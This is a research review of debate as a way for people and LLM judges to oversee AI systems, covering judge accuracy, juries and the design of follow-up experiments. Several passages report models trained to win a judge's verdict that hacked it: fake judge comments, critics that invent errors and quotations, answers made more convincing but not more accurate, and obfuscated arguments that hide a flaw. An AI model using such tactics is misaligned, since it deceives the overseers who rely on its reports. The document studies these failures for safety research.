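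### How much of the gain came from the debate

The 16-point rise is hard to interpret because the judges in that condition started at 41.3%, below the 50% expected from guessing. Judges in the other conditions started between 50% and 52%. Nobody had seen a debate yet, so the low start was probably due to chance differences in the participants or the claims. If all 92 judges had ignored the debate and tossed a coin for their second answer, their accuracy would still have risen by about nine points on average.

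A control group that answers twice without reading a relevant debate would show how much of this happens in practice. They could read a debate about another topic in between, to keep the time gap the same. A new group would probably start near 50%, so the useful results are the share of wrong answers that become right and the share of right answers that become wrong. If 54 judges started out wrong and 38 started out right, and 15% of each switched, about eight would change to the right answer and six to the wrong one, a gain of under three percentage points.

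Of the 23 judges who actually switched, 19 moved to the true answer and four moved away from it. If they had switched at random, about 13 or 14 would have moved towards the truth. So answering again probably explains only some of the 16 points.

This condition alone doesn't show that judges did better than a coin flip after reading the debate, because the 95% interval around their 57.6% accuracy runs from about 47% to 67%. The statistical test instead compared these answers with the judges' own earlier ones, which were unusually bad.

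The full experiment provides better evidence. Judges in both discussion conditions also read a debate and answered the same question again before they talked to anyone, so they can be combined with the 92 judges in the debate condition, for a total of 324. Their accuracy rose from 48.5% to 58.6% (interval about 53% to 64%), whereas random guessing would have raised it by less than two points. The true interval is somewhat wider because all the claims come from ten topics. Carro and colleagues did not plan this comparison, but it still supports the conclusion that debate helped, with a gain closer to 10 points than 16.

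The results for people with false general beliefs are less clear. In the debate condition, their accuracy rose from 20% to 44%. Some may have learned the right answer, or they may have lost confidence in their old belief and guessed. Accuracy among people with true general beliefs rose from 62% to 70%, which guessing wouldn't produce. Neither group's change was significant after correction.

The answer key may also contain errors, since Carro and colleagues wrote the claims themselves and no experts in these fields checked them. For example, they counted as true the general statement that 3D printing has made it possible to fabricate human organs, which a well-informed judge might dispute.

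### Did the benefit carry over to related questions?

The rise on related questions was not statistically significant. As further evidence that the benefit carries over, Carro and colleagues point out that judges did about as well on the related question (58.4%) as other judges did on the debated one (57.6%). But the interval for this difference runs from about 15 points in favour of the related question to 13 points in favour of the debated one. Judges who learned nothing about the related question would have scored 50%, about eight points below those who answered the debated question. That gap is within the interval, so the comparison can't rule out that nothing carried over.

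There is one hint that debating a single claim also weakens the broader belief behind it. After the debate, people with false general beliefs were right about 48% of the related questions. Before any debate, people with false general beliefs across all five conditions were right about 30% of the time. However, judges who had merely become unsure would also score close to 50%.

A clearer test would be to randomly assign judges to read a debate about either a related claim or an unrelated topic and ask both groups the same question. If the related debate helps, the judges who read it should answer more accurately.

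### What voting added

Carro and colleagues report the highest human-judge accuracy for confidence-weighted voting, where it rose from 45.8% before the debate to 65.3% after it (p = 0.028). With simple majority voting, it rose from 43.1% to 62.5%. The researchers calculated these votes from individual answers rather than having panels vote. They formed 72 groups of three people who had read the same debate, drawing on the debate condition and the two discussion conditions and using only answers given before any discussion.

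Combining votes this way is a sensible use of existing data, but it doesn't independently confirm that debate works, because the votes come from people already counted in the other results. Majority voting also makes the gain look larger. For three independent judges with accuracy near 50%, it multiplies the distance from 50% by about one and a half, which lowers scores below 50% and raises scores above it. If the judges go from 45% to 58%, their majority goes from about 43% to 62%, so a 13-point gain becomes a 19-point one. Carro and colleagues found almost exactly this pattern in their 72 groups, where members improved by 13 points on average and majority votes improved by 19. About a third of the improvement therefore comes from the arithmetic of voting, partly because voting lowers the starting score.

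Experimenters should compare a panel's final verdicts with its members' individual verdicts to find out whether the panel is worth the expense. The 324 people who read a debate and then answered the same question again were right 58.6% of the time on average, while simple majority votes were right 62.5% of the time. This gain of about four points is close to what Condorcet's theorem predicts for three judges with this accuracy, but 72 groups are too few to measure it well.

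The case for weighting votes by confidence is weaker still. Weighting raised the number of correct groups, out of 72, from 31 to 33 before the debate and from 45 to 47 after it, and gains that small could easily be chance. Other results do suggest that more confident judges are more often right. Among judges who had read a debate, those at least 75% confident were right 74% of the time, compared with 61% for everyone in that analysis. But confidence also rose in consultancies, where accuracy didn't, so an experimenter should check in each new setting that more confident judges are more accurate.

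The researchers could also have grouped the same people in many other ways. Averaging the results over thousands of random groupings would show how much the figures depend on which three people ended up together.

### Panels of LLM judges

Carro and colleagues also tested LLM judges. When the judges had no instructions about what to believe, GPT-5.2's accuracy rose from 85% to 90% after debates, while Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85% to 79%, though the fall was not statistically significant. Both models probably knew many of the answers already.

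The researchers formed panels of three or seven judges, instructing some to hold the true general belief and the others to hold the false one, with a majority of one for either belief. Increasing the panel from three judges to seven didn't significantly improve any method. This is weak evidence about the effect of panel size in general, because in half the panels the researchers assigned most judges the false belief. In panels of three copies of Claude Sonnet 4, the majority vote after the debate was right 95% of the time when most judges had the true belief and 12% of the time when most had the false one. Adding judges in the same ratio of beliefs would not fix the low accuracy of panels where most judges hold the false belief.

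Forced consensus lowered the accuracy of these three-judge panels from 49% to 44% during the discussion. The researchers did not test it with people. Most of the loss came from panels that started with a majority for the true belief, where accuracy dropped from 93% to 82%. Judges in the minority often gave in to the majority. In panels made up of copies of one model, minority judges who were right gave in more often than those who were wrong, though the difference could be due to chance.

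When judges discussed their decisions without having to reach consensus, seven-judge panels of different models improved from 58% to 64%, while panels of identical copies fell from 51% to 48%. The judges in the mixed panels also had different invented demographic profiles, so either the models or the profiles could explain the difference. Carro and colleagues call their panel results preliminary. They cite an argument that diverse juries might resist judge hacking, but their experiment doesn't test this because the debaters were not trained against any judge.

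### A follow-up experiment

An experiment could separate the effects of panel size, diversity and the rule for combining verdicts, and much of this can be done without the judges meeting. Suppose 210 people each judge 10 of 100 debates alone and state the probability that each answer is right, so that every debate gets 21 verdicts. The experimenter can repeatedly draw three or seven of these at random and combine them by majority vote, weighted vote or averaging the probabilities. Because the comparison uses the same judges and debates, differences in skill or difficulty can't explain the result. With 100 debates, it should measure the advantage of seven judges over one to within about four percentage points.

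These data would also show how many debates mislead most of their readers. A larger panel is more likely to reach the wrong verdict on those debates, and training a debater on verdicts creates an incentive to produce more of them.

To test the effect of diversity, the experimenter can recruit half the judges from each of two groups with opposite outlooks and balance the questions so that the true answer fits each outlook equally often. Some panels would then draw their members from one group and others from both. Both kinds of panel use the same pool of people, so their members have the same average skill.

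Mixing judges with different outlooks may improve accuracy only slightly. Suppose judges are right 80% of the time when the true answer fits their outlook and 60% of the time when it doesn't, and their errors are otherwise independent. With three judges, mixed panels would be right 79% of the time, and panels whose judges all share an outlook 77%. With seven judges, the figures would be 88% and 84%. Experimenters should therefore test diversity with larger panels, where the difference is bigger.

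Discussion does require new sessions, because talking changes people's answers. After judges read a debate and give individual verdicts, the experimenter can randomly assign panels of three to one of these conditions:

- The judges reread the transcript alone for ten minutes and then vote.
- The judges discuss the debate for ten minutes and then vote privately.
- The judges discuss the debate for ten minutes and must agree on one answer.

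Detecting a rise in panel accuracy from 65% to 75% takes about 330 independent panel verdicts per condition. If each panel judges five debates and its verdicts have a correlation of 0.05, the experiment needs about 79 panels of three, or 237 people, per condition.

The experimenter could save money by holding discussions only when judges disagree. Irving and Askell describe a data-labelling study that did this with pairs of people who had given different answers. If three independent judges are each right 65% of the time, they will all agree from the start in about a third of debates. But skipping those discussions would remove any chance of correcting a mistake that all three share, so the experimenter should first run a pilot to measure how often unanimous panels change their minds.

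The rereading condition tests whether extra time alone could explain any improvement. If judges who reread the transcript do as well as those who discuss it, the panel does not need to meet, and its members can vote separately at any time.

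## What happens when debaters are trained to win the judge's verdict

Most of the experiments described so far did not train debaters on the judge's verdicts. The debaters were people arguing as well as they could or language models following instructions, and the experimenters counted how many verdicts were correct. Developers who used debate as intended would run tens of thousands of debates and adjust the debaters after each batch to make them more likely to win. An accuracy of 88% in an experiment is therefore only the accuracy at the start of training. It could rise as honest debaters improve, or fall as dishonest ones learn what the judge will believe.

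### How a small error becomes the usual tactic

Suppose ordinary lies win 15% of debates, but one trick, such as quoting an invented expert, wins 60%. Suppose also that untrained debaters use the trick in 1% of the false cases they argue. In a simple model of training, each tactic becomes more common in proportion to how often it wins. The trick wins four times as often as the other lies, so the odds that a debater uses it instead of another lie quadruple with each round of training.

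| Rounds of training | False cases that use the trick | Judge accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1% | 85% |
| 1 | 4% | 83% |
| 2 | 14% | 79% |
| 3 | 39% | 67% |
| 4 | 72% | 53% |
| 5 | 91% | 44% |

The judge is as gullible in the last row as in the first, but an ordinary experiment run before training would not have revealed the trick.

Real training takes much smaller steps. The honest debater also learns, and if it finds a reply that judges accept, the trick stops working. Training can't reward a trick that debaters never try, but they can arrive at one gradually. For example, a slightly more emphatic speech wins slightly more often, then an even more emphatic one does, until the debaters write in a way they never would have at the start.

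Random mistakes don't have this effect. A judge who is distracted in one debate out of ten helps every tactic about equally, so debaters learn nothing from the distraction. Errors are dangerous when a debater can trigger them on purpose and many judges share them. Learning to trigger these errors may also be easier than learning the subject, because the same trick works on many questions, while each question needs its own correct answer.

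For most of training, a reward model judges the debates in place of people. It learns the mistakes in the human verdicts and makes some of its own, and debaters can exploit either kind.

### Training on approval without an opponent

*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) showed part of this process in an experiment with people. The researchers used reinforcement learning from human feedback to train models that answered questions about QuALITY stories and wrote programs. People had roughly three to ten minutes to decide whether an answer was correct. Training made the answers more convincing without making them more accurate. The share of wrong answers that people accepted rose by about 24 percentage points for the stories and 18 for the programs, although nobody had told the models to mislead anyone.

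Those models are now old, and no opponent pointed out their errors, so the figures are poor estimates of how often a current debater would fool a judge. Later researchers added an opponent but used LLM judges instead of people.

Elasky and colleagues point out that accepting a wrong answer matters more in training than rejecting a right one, because it teaches the model that flawed reasoning is acceptable, while rejecting a right answer only withholds a reward. In the three pairings of models where debate helped, adding a critic cut the share of wrong answers the judge accepted by 7 to 10 percentage points and left the share of right answers the judge rejected about the same. In the other two pairings, the judge tended to summarize the critic's objections without checking them. None of these debaters had been trained on the judge's verdicts, so the critics had not yet learned what the judge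 would accept unchecked.

### Two training experiments with different results

The first encouraging result came from debates about stories. In *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy*, debaters trained on two-option QuALITY questions and had to defend the false answer half the time. Training the debaters made an LLM judge more accurate. But because the debaters were assigned their answers, training could only change how well they argued, so the experiment couldn't show whether debate teaches a model to give better answers.

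Two experiments from 2026 trained debaters this way on mathematics problems. In both, one model, the proposer, wrote its own solution and a critic attacked it. An LLM judge then accepted or rejected the solution. Training rewarded the proposer when the judge accepted it and the critic when the judge rejected it. After training, the developer keeps only the proposer's first answer, so that answer's accuracy is what matters to a user.

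In *Research update: RL on debate games shows proposal accuracy uplift alongside judge hacking*, Wells, Velja and colleagues (2026) used the openly available Qwen3-30B as both proposer and critic, and the smaller Llama 3.1 8B as judge. The proposer's solutions became more accurate during training. By the end, they were more accurate than when the proposer was trained on the judge's approval without a critic, but less accurate than when it was trained on the answer key.

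In the version where the critic spoke twice, the judge's verdicts got sharply worse after the first 50 training steps, mainly because the judge rejected more and more correct solutions. The critic had learned to condemn every solution in harsh, emotional language. It also learned to call a solution correct in its first speech and then attack it in its last, when the proposer could no longer reply.

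Solutions can improve while the judge becomes less reliable, as happened here. Suppose the critic is so aggressive that the judge accepts only 20% of correct solutions and 5% of wrong ones. With equal numbers of each, the judge is right 57.5% of the time. But a correct solution still gets four times as much reward as a wrong one on average, and the training method compares each solution with other attempts at the same problem. Training therefore still favors correct solutions. It would stop doing so if the critic got the judge to reject everything.

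Wells and colleagues call their results "signs-of-life". They plotted runs from a single random seed and put more work into the debate instructions than into those for the comparison without a critic. They attribute the false criticism to the rules, which always reward the critic for a rejection and give it the last word.

*Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (Kenton, Janzer and colleagues, 2026) reports a more favourable result. RLAIF is reinforcement learning from AI feedback, in which an LLM judge provides the reward. Unlike the 2024 study led by Kenton, this one trained the debaters. The same Gemini 2.5 Flash-class model played both proposer and critic, and the judge was the weaker Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, which stayed unchanged.

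Without a critic, the proposer's reward kept rising after its accuracy had begun to fall. The proposer learned to insert comments into its solutions as if the judge had written them, such as a comment saying the judge was convinced. These comments appeared in about 90% of solutions by the time training was 30% complete, and in nearly all of them by 60%. The judge's written evaluations shrank from about 3,000 words to 500 and became more superficial.

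With a critic, the judge stayed about as reliable for much longer and the proposer's accuracy levelled off near its peak. The peaks themselves were close together:

| Source of the reward | Peak accuracy on new problems |
|---|---|
| LLM judge, no critic | 72.6% |
| LLM judge, with a critic | 74.7% |
| Answer key | 77.3% |

Debate closed about 45% of the gap between the other two. More importantly, accuracy didn't collapse after it peaked. This matters because Kenton and colleagues used the answer key to find each peak, and a developer without one wouldn't know when to stop training.

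This comparison calls for caution because the debate runs used a learning rate four times lower, for stability, and only half of each batch trained the proposer. Slower learning could delay hacking even if the critic contributed nothing. But it wouldn't easily explain the higher peak, and tests between earlier and later versions of the players suggested that both players had mostly stopped improving after about 40% of training. A run without a critic at the same low learning rate would show whether slower learning explains the delay.

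### Why the critic needed a word limit

The favourable result depended on limiting the length of critiques. When critics could write as much as they liked, they wrote longer and longer attacks and soon won on almost every problem. Kenton and colleagues therefore limited critiques to 50, 100 or 150 words and reduced the critic's reward when it exceeded the limit. They think judge hacking will probably happen unless the rules restrain the players. But a strict limit also prevents the critic from explaining a subtle error properly.

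Instructions to be honest did not offset the reward for winning. One version told the critic to confirm correct solutions and warned that misleading the judge would be a failure. The critic often conceded early in training, but by the end it rarely did, and it behaved just like a critic instructed to find the strongest case against the solution. Experimenters running human studies can therefore infer little from an instruction such as "do not exaggerate" about what debaters will do once they are rewarded for doing the opposite.

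Training debaters to win can also favour honesty. When the researchers told the proposer to give wrong answers, it learned during training to ignore them and solve the problems, because correct solutions won more often. But when the critic had similar instructions and a weaker judge, it kept inventing errors and the judge kept believing it.

Kenton and colleagues had weakened this judge by taking away its private reasoning and limiting its replies to fewer than 50 words. Even with ordinary instructions, the critic then won largely by bluffing, and made up quotations from the solution. Letting the proposer answer the critic raised the judge's accuracy nearly to the stronger judge's level. The same rebuttal had not helped the stronger judge. A rebuttal may therefore help more when the judge can't solve the problem alone, as would be the case for human judges.

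In their blog post about the experiment, Brown-Cohen and Kenton compare the critic to a defence attorney, who should argue as hard as possible whatever the truth. They mostly don't mind if the critic lies, so long as the proposer's first answer ends up correct. This makes sense for a developer, but it changes what counts as success. A study needs to report both judge accuracy and the proposer's accuracy, because judge accuracy alone would have made the training by Wells and colleagues look like a failure, while the proposer's accuracy alone would not have revealed the judge hacking.

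### Does the opponent have to be trained?

Best-of-N selection takes less compute than training and can be used to study the same pressure. A model writes N drafts, and the experimenter keeps the one the judge rates highest. A larger N imitates more training. Khan and colleagues used this method for their AI debaters, and found that debaters won most and LLM judges were most accurate when the model choosing among the drafts was the same as the judge. At that level of pressure, selecting arguments that pleased the judge also helped it judge accurately.

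Arcadia Alignment's *Debate with self-play best-of-N optimization* (2026) optimized each side of the debate separately to win over the judge on programming, logic and formal proof tasks. The researchers generated 50 solutions per question, 50 critiques of each solution and 20 rebuttals of each critique. On programming questions, selecting the solutions the judge liked best lowered accuracy. Adding a critic removed this effect. But selecting the strongest critiques instead of ordinary ones made no clear difference, which suggests that the critic may not need training.

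Kenton and colleagues found the opposite in preliminary runs, where fixed critics did no better than no critic. The disagreement matters because a fixed critic can't learn to fool the judge. Arcadia Alignment's main results cover only 28 questions, and the researchers acknowledge that training may help the critic only once the proposer has learned to beat a fixed one. Best-of-N selection also chooses among drafts for each question separately, so it can't train a debater to use a trick that works across questions.

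### Would people fall for the same tricks?

No human judged the debates in any of these training experiments. A solution that includes a remark about how convinced the judge is would probably not fool a person, and capital letters might annoy people more than persuade them. But people get tired and resist conclusions that clash with their beliefs, weaknesses that these LLM judges may lack. In the experiment by Liu and colleagues, rewritten speeches shifted human verdicts, which suggests that some such weaknesses persist even when an opponent replies.

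The judge in Kenton and colleagues' experiment also had an advantage that people supervising a far more capable system wouldn't have, since it could solve about two thirds of the problems on its own. But it couldn't learn from the debates it judged, whereas a person who has seen through a trick once may recognize it the next time and can warn others.

Brown-Cohen and Kenton expect LLM judges to provide the reward in practice because a single attempt at a task can run to millions of tokens, too many for a person to read quickly. People would design the rules and audit the results. They also suspect that debaters trained hard enough against any fixed judge, however intelligent, will find its flaws unless something in the training prevents it. If they are right, using a better judge would only delay this.

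### Arguments with a flaw nobody can find

A dishonest debater can also win when the judge makes no mistake. Barnes and Christiano called this the problem of obfuscated arguments in a 2020 update on OpenAI's debate research.

Suppose two debaters dispute whether a factory's control program can ever open two particular valves at once. The dishonest debater says it can't, divides all the situations the program might encounter into 1,000 groups, and claims that each group is safe. The argument is valid, so if all 1,000 claims are true, the conclusion is too. One claim is false, but finding it would take more computing than either debater has. The honest debater knows from hundreds of similar programs that this design fails, but doesn't know which claim is false.

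If the honest debater has to name the faulty group, it has one chance in a thousand of picking the right one. The judge can check the group the debater names and will almost always find that it is safe. Telling judges to distrust long arguments doesn't help, because a true claim that a program is safe may need an argument of exactly the same form. The dishonest debater needs an argument long enough to hide a flaw, but it doesn't need to know where the flaw is.

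The problem comes from what debate theory requires of the honest debater. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (2023) notes that the original framework assumed an honest debater able to simulate AI systems for an exponential number of steps. The paper's protocols let an honest debater win with a manageable amount of computation, even if its opponent has far more. These protocols work when an efficient honest argument exists, but in the valve example the honest debater has only a well-founded suspicion.

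Brown-Cohen and colleagues (2025) proposed prover-estimator debate. One debater, the prover, breaks its claim into smaller ones. The other, the estimator, states how likely each smaller claim is to be true. The prover then picks an estimate it disputes, and the two repeat the process on that claim. The estimator only has to give probabilities that the prover can't show to be wrong, so it doesn't have to find the flaw in the prover's argument.

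In the valve example, the estimator could give each group a 99.7% chance of being safe. If the groups are independent, the chance that all 1,000 are safe is only 5%. The prover can't tell the faulty group from the others either, so it has no good way to choose which estimate to challenge.

But the estimator could give the same answers about a program that is safe. The prover could show that any one group deserves 100% instead of 99.7%, but the judge would have to accept 1,000 of these tiny corrections to reach the right conclusion. The guarantee therefore depends on stability, which means that small errors in the probabilities of the parts don't change the conclusion much. Under that condition, an honest debater can win with about as much computation as its opponent. An argument with several independent lines of evidence may be stable, but a chain of 1,000 claims that must all be true is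 not.

Nobody knows how many important questions have stable arguments. Even when a winning strategy exists, training may not find it. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (Buhl et al., 2025) includes exploration guarantees among its assumptions, meaning some assurance that the debaters don't avoid trying certain strategies during training. The sketch also concerns settings where a few mistakes are tolerable and developers can keep correcting the system while it is in use.

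In human experiments, researchers can look for obfuscated arguments by asking honest debaters, after each loss, whether they could have found the error with unlimited time. If so, a better procedure might give them the chance to find it, but training the judge won't help if they couldn't have found it even then.

### When a person rules on one small claim

Prover-estimator debate is a form of recursive debate, in which debaters keep splitting the disputed claim until a person can judge the part that remains. The debate about the count of primes worked this way.

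*Debate is efficient with your time* (Brown-Cohen and colleagues, 2026) studies how little of a debate a judge needs to inspect. It defines debate query complexity as the smallest number of bits the judge must inspect to decide the debate correctly. For problems that debate can settle efficiently, this number grows only with the logarithm of the problem's size, so making a problem a thousand times larger adds only a roughly fixed number of bits. This measure leaves out the work of understanding what is read, and a person may need an hour of background before a one-line question about law or biology makes sense.

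Recursive debate also depends more on each human answer. *dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight* describes the procedure as a program that asks people questions at the ends of the branching argument. Asking several people at each end helps with random errors but not with mistakes that people share.

Training can also steer debates towards such mistakes. Suppose people are reliably wrong about 1% of small claims, and a dishonest debater can split its case in 200 ways, each ending in a different small claim. If those claims are a random sample, there is an 87% chance that people are wrong about at least one of them, in which case the debater only has to learn which one to use. A judge who is right about 99% of randomly chosen claims may therefore be a poor judge of the claims that trained debaters present.

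### Can a jury resist judge hacking?

Voudouris, Witte and Akata (2026) treat this as a general threat to debate. According to Carro and colleagues, they argue that judges' systematic errors could let dishonest debaters win, and that researchers urgently need solutions. They propose juries as one solution, on theoretical grounds.

The idea is plausible if different people have different weaknesses. A trick that fools a random 30% of people fools a majority in only 13% of seven-person juries, so training rewards it less often.

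But a trick that fools 60% of people fools 71% of such juries, so training will drop the first trick and keep this one. A jury therefore protects the verdict only if no available trick fools most of its members. Choosing jurors with different outlooks could help, because a trick that flatters one group may put off another. Varied outlooks would help less with a weakness that nearly everyone shares, such as losing track of a long argument.

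Selecting jurors at random for each debate might also help, since debaters can't tailor their speeches to people they can't predict. To test whether juries resist hacking, an experimenter would have to train one set of debaters on individual verdicts and another on jury verdicts, then compare how often each set wins with a false answer.

### Train, test on new people, update, repeat

An experiment could measure how human accuracy changes as debaters are trained, but people can't supply all the verdicts. Wells and colleagues ran 512 debates per training step. At that rate, people would need more than 8,500 hours to judge a hundred steps, assuming ten minutes per verdict. The debaters therefore have to train against a model of the judges, while people test the result at intervals.

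Such models are under development. *Models of Humans for Adjudicating AI Debate*, a project to predict how people decide debates, planned a first version for September 2026. An experimenter could also fine-tune a language model on verdicts from a pilot. Either model should predict what share of people would choose each side, including when most would be wrong. Its accuracy at finding the true answer doesn't matter here, because a model that isn't fooled by the tricks that fool people would hide the problem under study.

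The experiment then runs in cycles:

1. Collect human verdicts on debates between untrained debaters, and fit the judge model to them. Check its predictions on new questions and new people.
2. Train the debaters to win the judge model's verdicts. Save copies at fixed points, for example after 0, 25, 50, 75 and 100 steps.
3. Have each saved pair debate new questions with known answers, and randomly assign people who have never judged these debaters to the different pairs.
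4. Add the new human verdicts to the judge model's data, fit it again, and resume training.
5. Repeat at least twice, with new questions and new people each time.

The main result is a graph with the amount of training on the horizontal axis and accuracy on the vertical, with one line for people and one for the judge model. The two lines together help to explain what the debaters have learned:

| Judge model's accuracy | People's accuracy | Likely explanation |
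|---|---|---|
| Falls | Holds | The debaters exploit quirks of the model |
| Falls | Falls | The debaters exploit errors that people share |
| Holds | Falls | The model misses an error that people make |
| Holds | Holds | Training has found no successful trick so far |

Comparing cycles shows whether updating the judge model helps. If people's accuracy at the end of training rises from 60% in the first cycle to 70% in the second and 77% in the third, the updates are removing the debaters' best tricks. If accuracy stays near 60%, the debaters are finding a new trick each time.

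Detecting a fall in judges' accuracy from 85% to 75% between two points in training takes about 250 independent verdicts at each point. If each judge gives five verdicts with a correlation of 0.05, the number needed rises to 300. Five points, three cycles and two conditions then require 9,000 verdicts from 1,800 people, or about 1,500 hours of judging. The second condition should be an adviser that trains for just as long with no opponent. Judges' accuracy may fall with the adviser too, and the difference between the two falls measures the opponent's effect.

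In each cycle, some judges should also see debates from the original, untrained debaters. If judges' accuracy on those debates changes too, the cause is a difference in the judges or questions rather than training. Every saved pair of debaters also needs the same word limit.

The experimenter should count false answers that people accept separately from true answers that they reject. Because debaters in these tests are assigned their answers, the experimenter should also let each saved debater answer the questions freely. This shows whether the system a user would get is becoming more accurate, regardless of how the verdicts change.

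A team without the means to train a model can start with best-of-N selection. The judge model picks the best of 1, 4, 16 or 64 drafts of each speech, and people judge debates made with each number of drafts. This costs much less than training, and a fall in human accuracy would already be a warning. If accuracy held steady, that would be weaker evidence, because 64 drafts are unlikely to include a tactic that the model would almost never try without training.

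## Making the experiment resemble the intended use

People might judge debates about short stories well and still fail at the work a developer wants them to do. A student who spends ten minutes on a finished transcript is in a very different position from an engineer deciding whether to rely on two weeks' worth of AI research. Experimenters can't remove every difference, but they can test which ones change the verdicts.

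### Describing the use first

The design depends on who will judge, what work they will judge, how long they will have, how serious a mistake would be, and whether people will judge every case or only supply data for an LLM judge.

*An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* describes one use in enough detail to imitate. An AI company has an agent do AI research that would take a person 5 to 15 days. The agent works in a sealed data centre for perhaps 12 hours and sends back something like a research paper, after which the developers reset the data centre. A second copy of the model, trained to check papers, then debates the paper several times, and the developers use the paper only if it is judged true every time. A model that simulates human judges decides most of these debates, and it rules only on the small claim left at the end of each one. An experiment for this use should therefore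 measure how well people judge such small claims, rather than whole papers, and how well the model predicts their answers.

The question put to the judge should depend on how much harm each kind of mistake does. If accepting a flawed report does nine times as much harm as rejecting a sound one, a judge should accept only reports that are at least 90% likely to be sound. In most experiments, judges choose the answer they think is more likely to be true, which sets the threshold at 50%.

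Which errors matter depends on the role people will have in real use. If they judge every case, one tired judge can let a bad report through. If they only supply training data for an LLM judge, one person's mistake hardly matters, but an error that most of them share will affect every case the LLM decides.

A developer can also change how debate is used so that it resembles the experiment. *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists* points out that most social science tries to explain how people behave in everyday life, while alignment research is closer to engineering. If judges have done well only in experiments with verified quotations and 150-word speeches, the developer can require both in real use, which may be easier than showing that judges do well without them.

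### Measuring the differences that remain

For the other differences, the experimenter can start from a condition in which people judge well and change one thing at a time.

| Difference from the laboratory | Variation | What to compare |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody knows the answer, and both debaters may be wrong | Include debates in which both answers are false or the evidence can't settle the question, and let judges decline | Confident verdicts on those debates |
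| The work comes from a long agent task | Put the same flaw in a record of 5, 50 or 500 pages, with the same judging time | Share of judges who catch it |
| The question involves values | Attach the same figures to a neutral subject and to a divisive one | Accuracy on the factual part |
| People judge for months and errors are rare | Make 50%, 20% or 5% of the answers false for different groups | Share of false answers accepted |
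| Verdicts have consequences | Let some verdicts decide something real, and make rejection inconvenient | Both kinds of error |

In most experiments the judge knows that one of the two answers is true, so it makes sense to pick the less bad one. That no longer makes sense when both can be false. The first variation shows whether judges notice that both can be false.

Experiments on long tasks also need a group at each task length that judges the record without a debate. If judges become less accurate on longer tasks when they have no debate, but not when they have one, the debaters are probably directing them to the right pages.

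In the variation for value questions, experimenters might tell some judges that a table of results comes from a trial of two road surfaces, and tell others that the same table comes from a trial of two policing policies. The correct interpretation of the figures is known in both cases. This measures how much a divisive subject interferes with people's reading of evidence. It can't show whether they judge values well, a problem the safety case sketch avoids by excluding value judgements.

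Studying rare errors takes many debates. Detecting a rise from 20% to 40% in the share of false answers that judges accept takes about 82 independent verdicts on false answers in each group. In the group where only 5% of answers are false, that means 1,640 debates, or more than 270 hours of judging at ten minutes each. The extra time may be justified because rarity changes what a judge experiences. A judge who rejects 80% of false answers and 10% of true ones does well in a balanced experiment. When only 5% of answers are false, 70% of that judge's rejections are mistakes, and a judge who learns this may stop raising objections.

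Bonuses for correct verdicts reproduce only some of the stakes. At a company, rejecting a report can delay a project and annoy colleagues. An experimenter could imitate this by requiring judges to spend half an hour justifying each rejection in writing, but letting them accept without explanation.

Differences between the experiment and real use may do harm in combination even if each is harmless alone. Testing every combination of five changes would take 32 conditions, but seven are enough for a first look: the original condition, one for each change, and one with all five. If each change alone lowers accuracy by three points but all five together lower it by 30, rather than 15, the changes worsen each other's effects, and the separate results are a poor guide to real use.

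### Can LLM judges stand in for people?

If a developer plans to use an LLM judge, experiments should test that judge. If people will do the judging but the experiment uses an LLM in their place, the experimenter needs evidence that the LLM makes the same mistakes people do.

LLM judges are attractive stand-ins for people because they are cheap. Carro and colleagues collected more than 75,000 decisions from LLM judges and 507 from people. But repeated verdicts from one model add little information. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (2026) estimated the correlation between errors in panels that use a single model. On one benchmark it was 0.94 to 0.97 for Qwen3 models and 0.66 to 0.71 for the stronger MiniMax models. At a correlation of 0.95, seven verdicts on the same item are worth about as much as one, and at 0.7 they are worth about 1.3 independent verdicts. Panels that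 mixed model families also did worse than they would have if their members' errors had been independent.

The stronger models in that study were also less biased. A measure of preference for padded answers fell from 0.55 for the smallest model to about 0.13. This makes the stronger models better judges but could make them worse stand-ins for people, who may keep biases that the models lose.

Kenton and colleagues used LLM judges in place of people on nine sets of questions. Debate beat assigned consultancy on all of them, but some of the other results may apply only to language models. Judges that reasoned in writing before answering did no better, and often did worse. The researchers suspect that weak judges paid attention to their own reasoning instead of the debaters' better arguments. The two judges from Google's Gemini family also rated GPT-3.5 lower as a debater than its general ability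 would suggest, perhaps because models prefer text from their own family. Judging a debate may also be unfamiliar to models, because developers train them mainly to answer questions directly. The researchers therefore recommend comparisons with human judges.

In the 2026 experiment by Carro and colleagues, people benefited from the debates. Using GPT-5.2 as a stand-in for them would have predicted a smaller benefit, and using Claude Sonnet 4 would have predicted a small loss. The comparison is unequal, though, because both models could answer most of the questions before the debates, while people were close to guessing. A fairer test would use questions on which the model and the people start equally uncertain.

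Elasky and colleagues offer a way to check whether debate is likely to help a particular judge. Debate helped only when the critic was better than the unaided judge at telling right answers from wrong ones and the judge checked the critic's claims. In one pairing where debate didn't help, the judge did its own checking in 67% to 82% of its correct verdicts without a critic, but in only 16% to 31% with one. The two conditions always held or failed together in the five pairings, so we can't tell from the data which matters more.

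The same check would work with people. In a pilot, the experimenter can compare the debaters' accuracy with the judges' unaided accuracy and record whether judges open the cited passage or run the test that a critic mentions. If judges stop doing so once a critic has spoken, the experimenter could require them to do one or the other before each verdict.

Elasky and colleagues also found that judges gave the same verdict 94% to 99% of the time whether or not they saw the rebuttals that followed the opening speeches. If human judges behave the same way, experimenters could save a lot of reading time by leaving rebuttals out. But the judges in that study could see the whole problem, and the tasks were programming and logic puzzles with automatic answer keys. A person judging a dispute about an unfamiliar field may need the rebuttals.

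### Measuring accuracy as the capability gap grows

Experiments can only use debaters that already exist, so developers need a way to estimate how judges will do against stronger ones. In *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025) studied this by having models of different strengths play four games in which one side oversees the other. They gave each model separate Elo ratings as overseer and as opponent, and plotted both against its general rating on Chatbot Arena, a site where people compare chatbots' answers.

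On three of four question sets, stronger models were better at judging debates but no better at defeating a judge as debaters. Engels and colleagues attribute this to the adversarial format and consider it promising. On the fourth set, stronger models were hardly better at judging either.

They then estimated how often oversight would succeed when the strongest system is 400 points above the first overseer, a gap at which people would prefer the weaker model's answer about one time in eleven. They allowed a chain of overseers, each supervising a slightly stronger model. The success rate was 51.7% for debate and between 9% and 14% for the other games. Debate's lead may partly reflect its rules, because a judge who guesses between two answers is right half the time.

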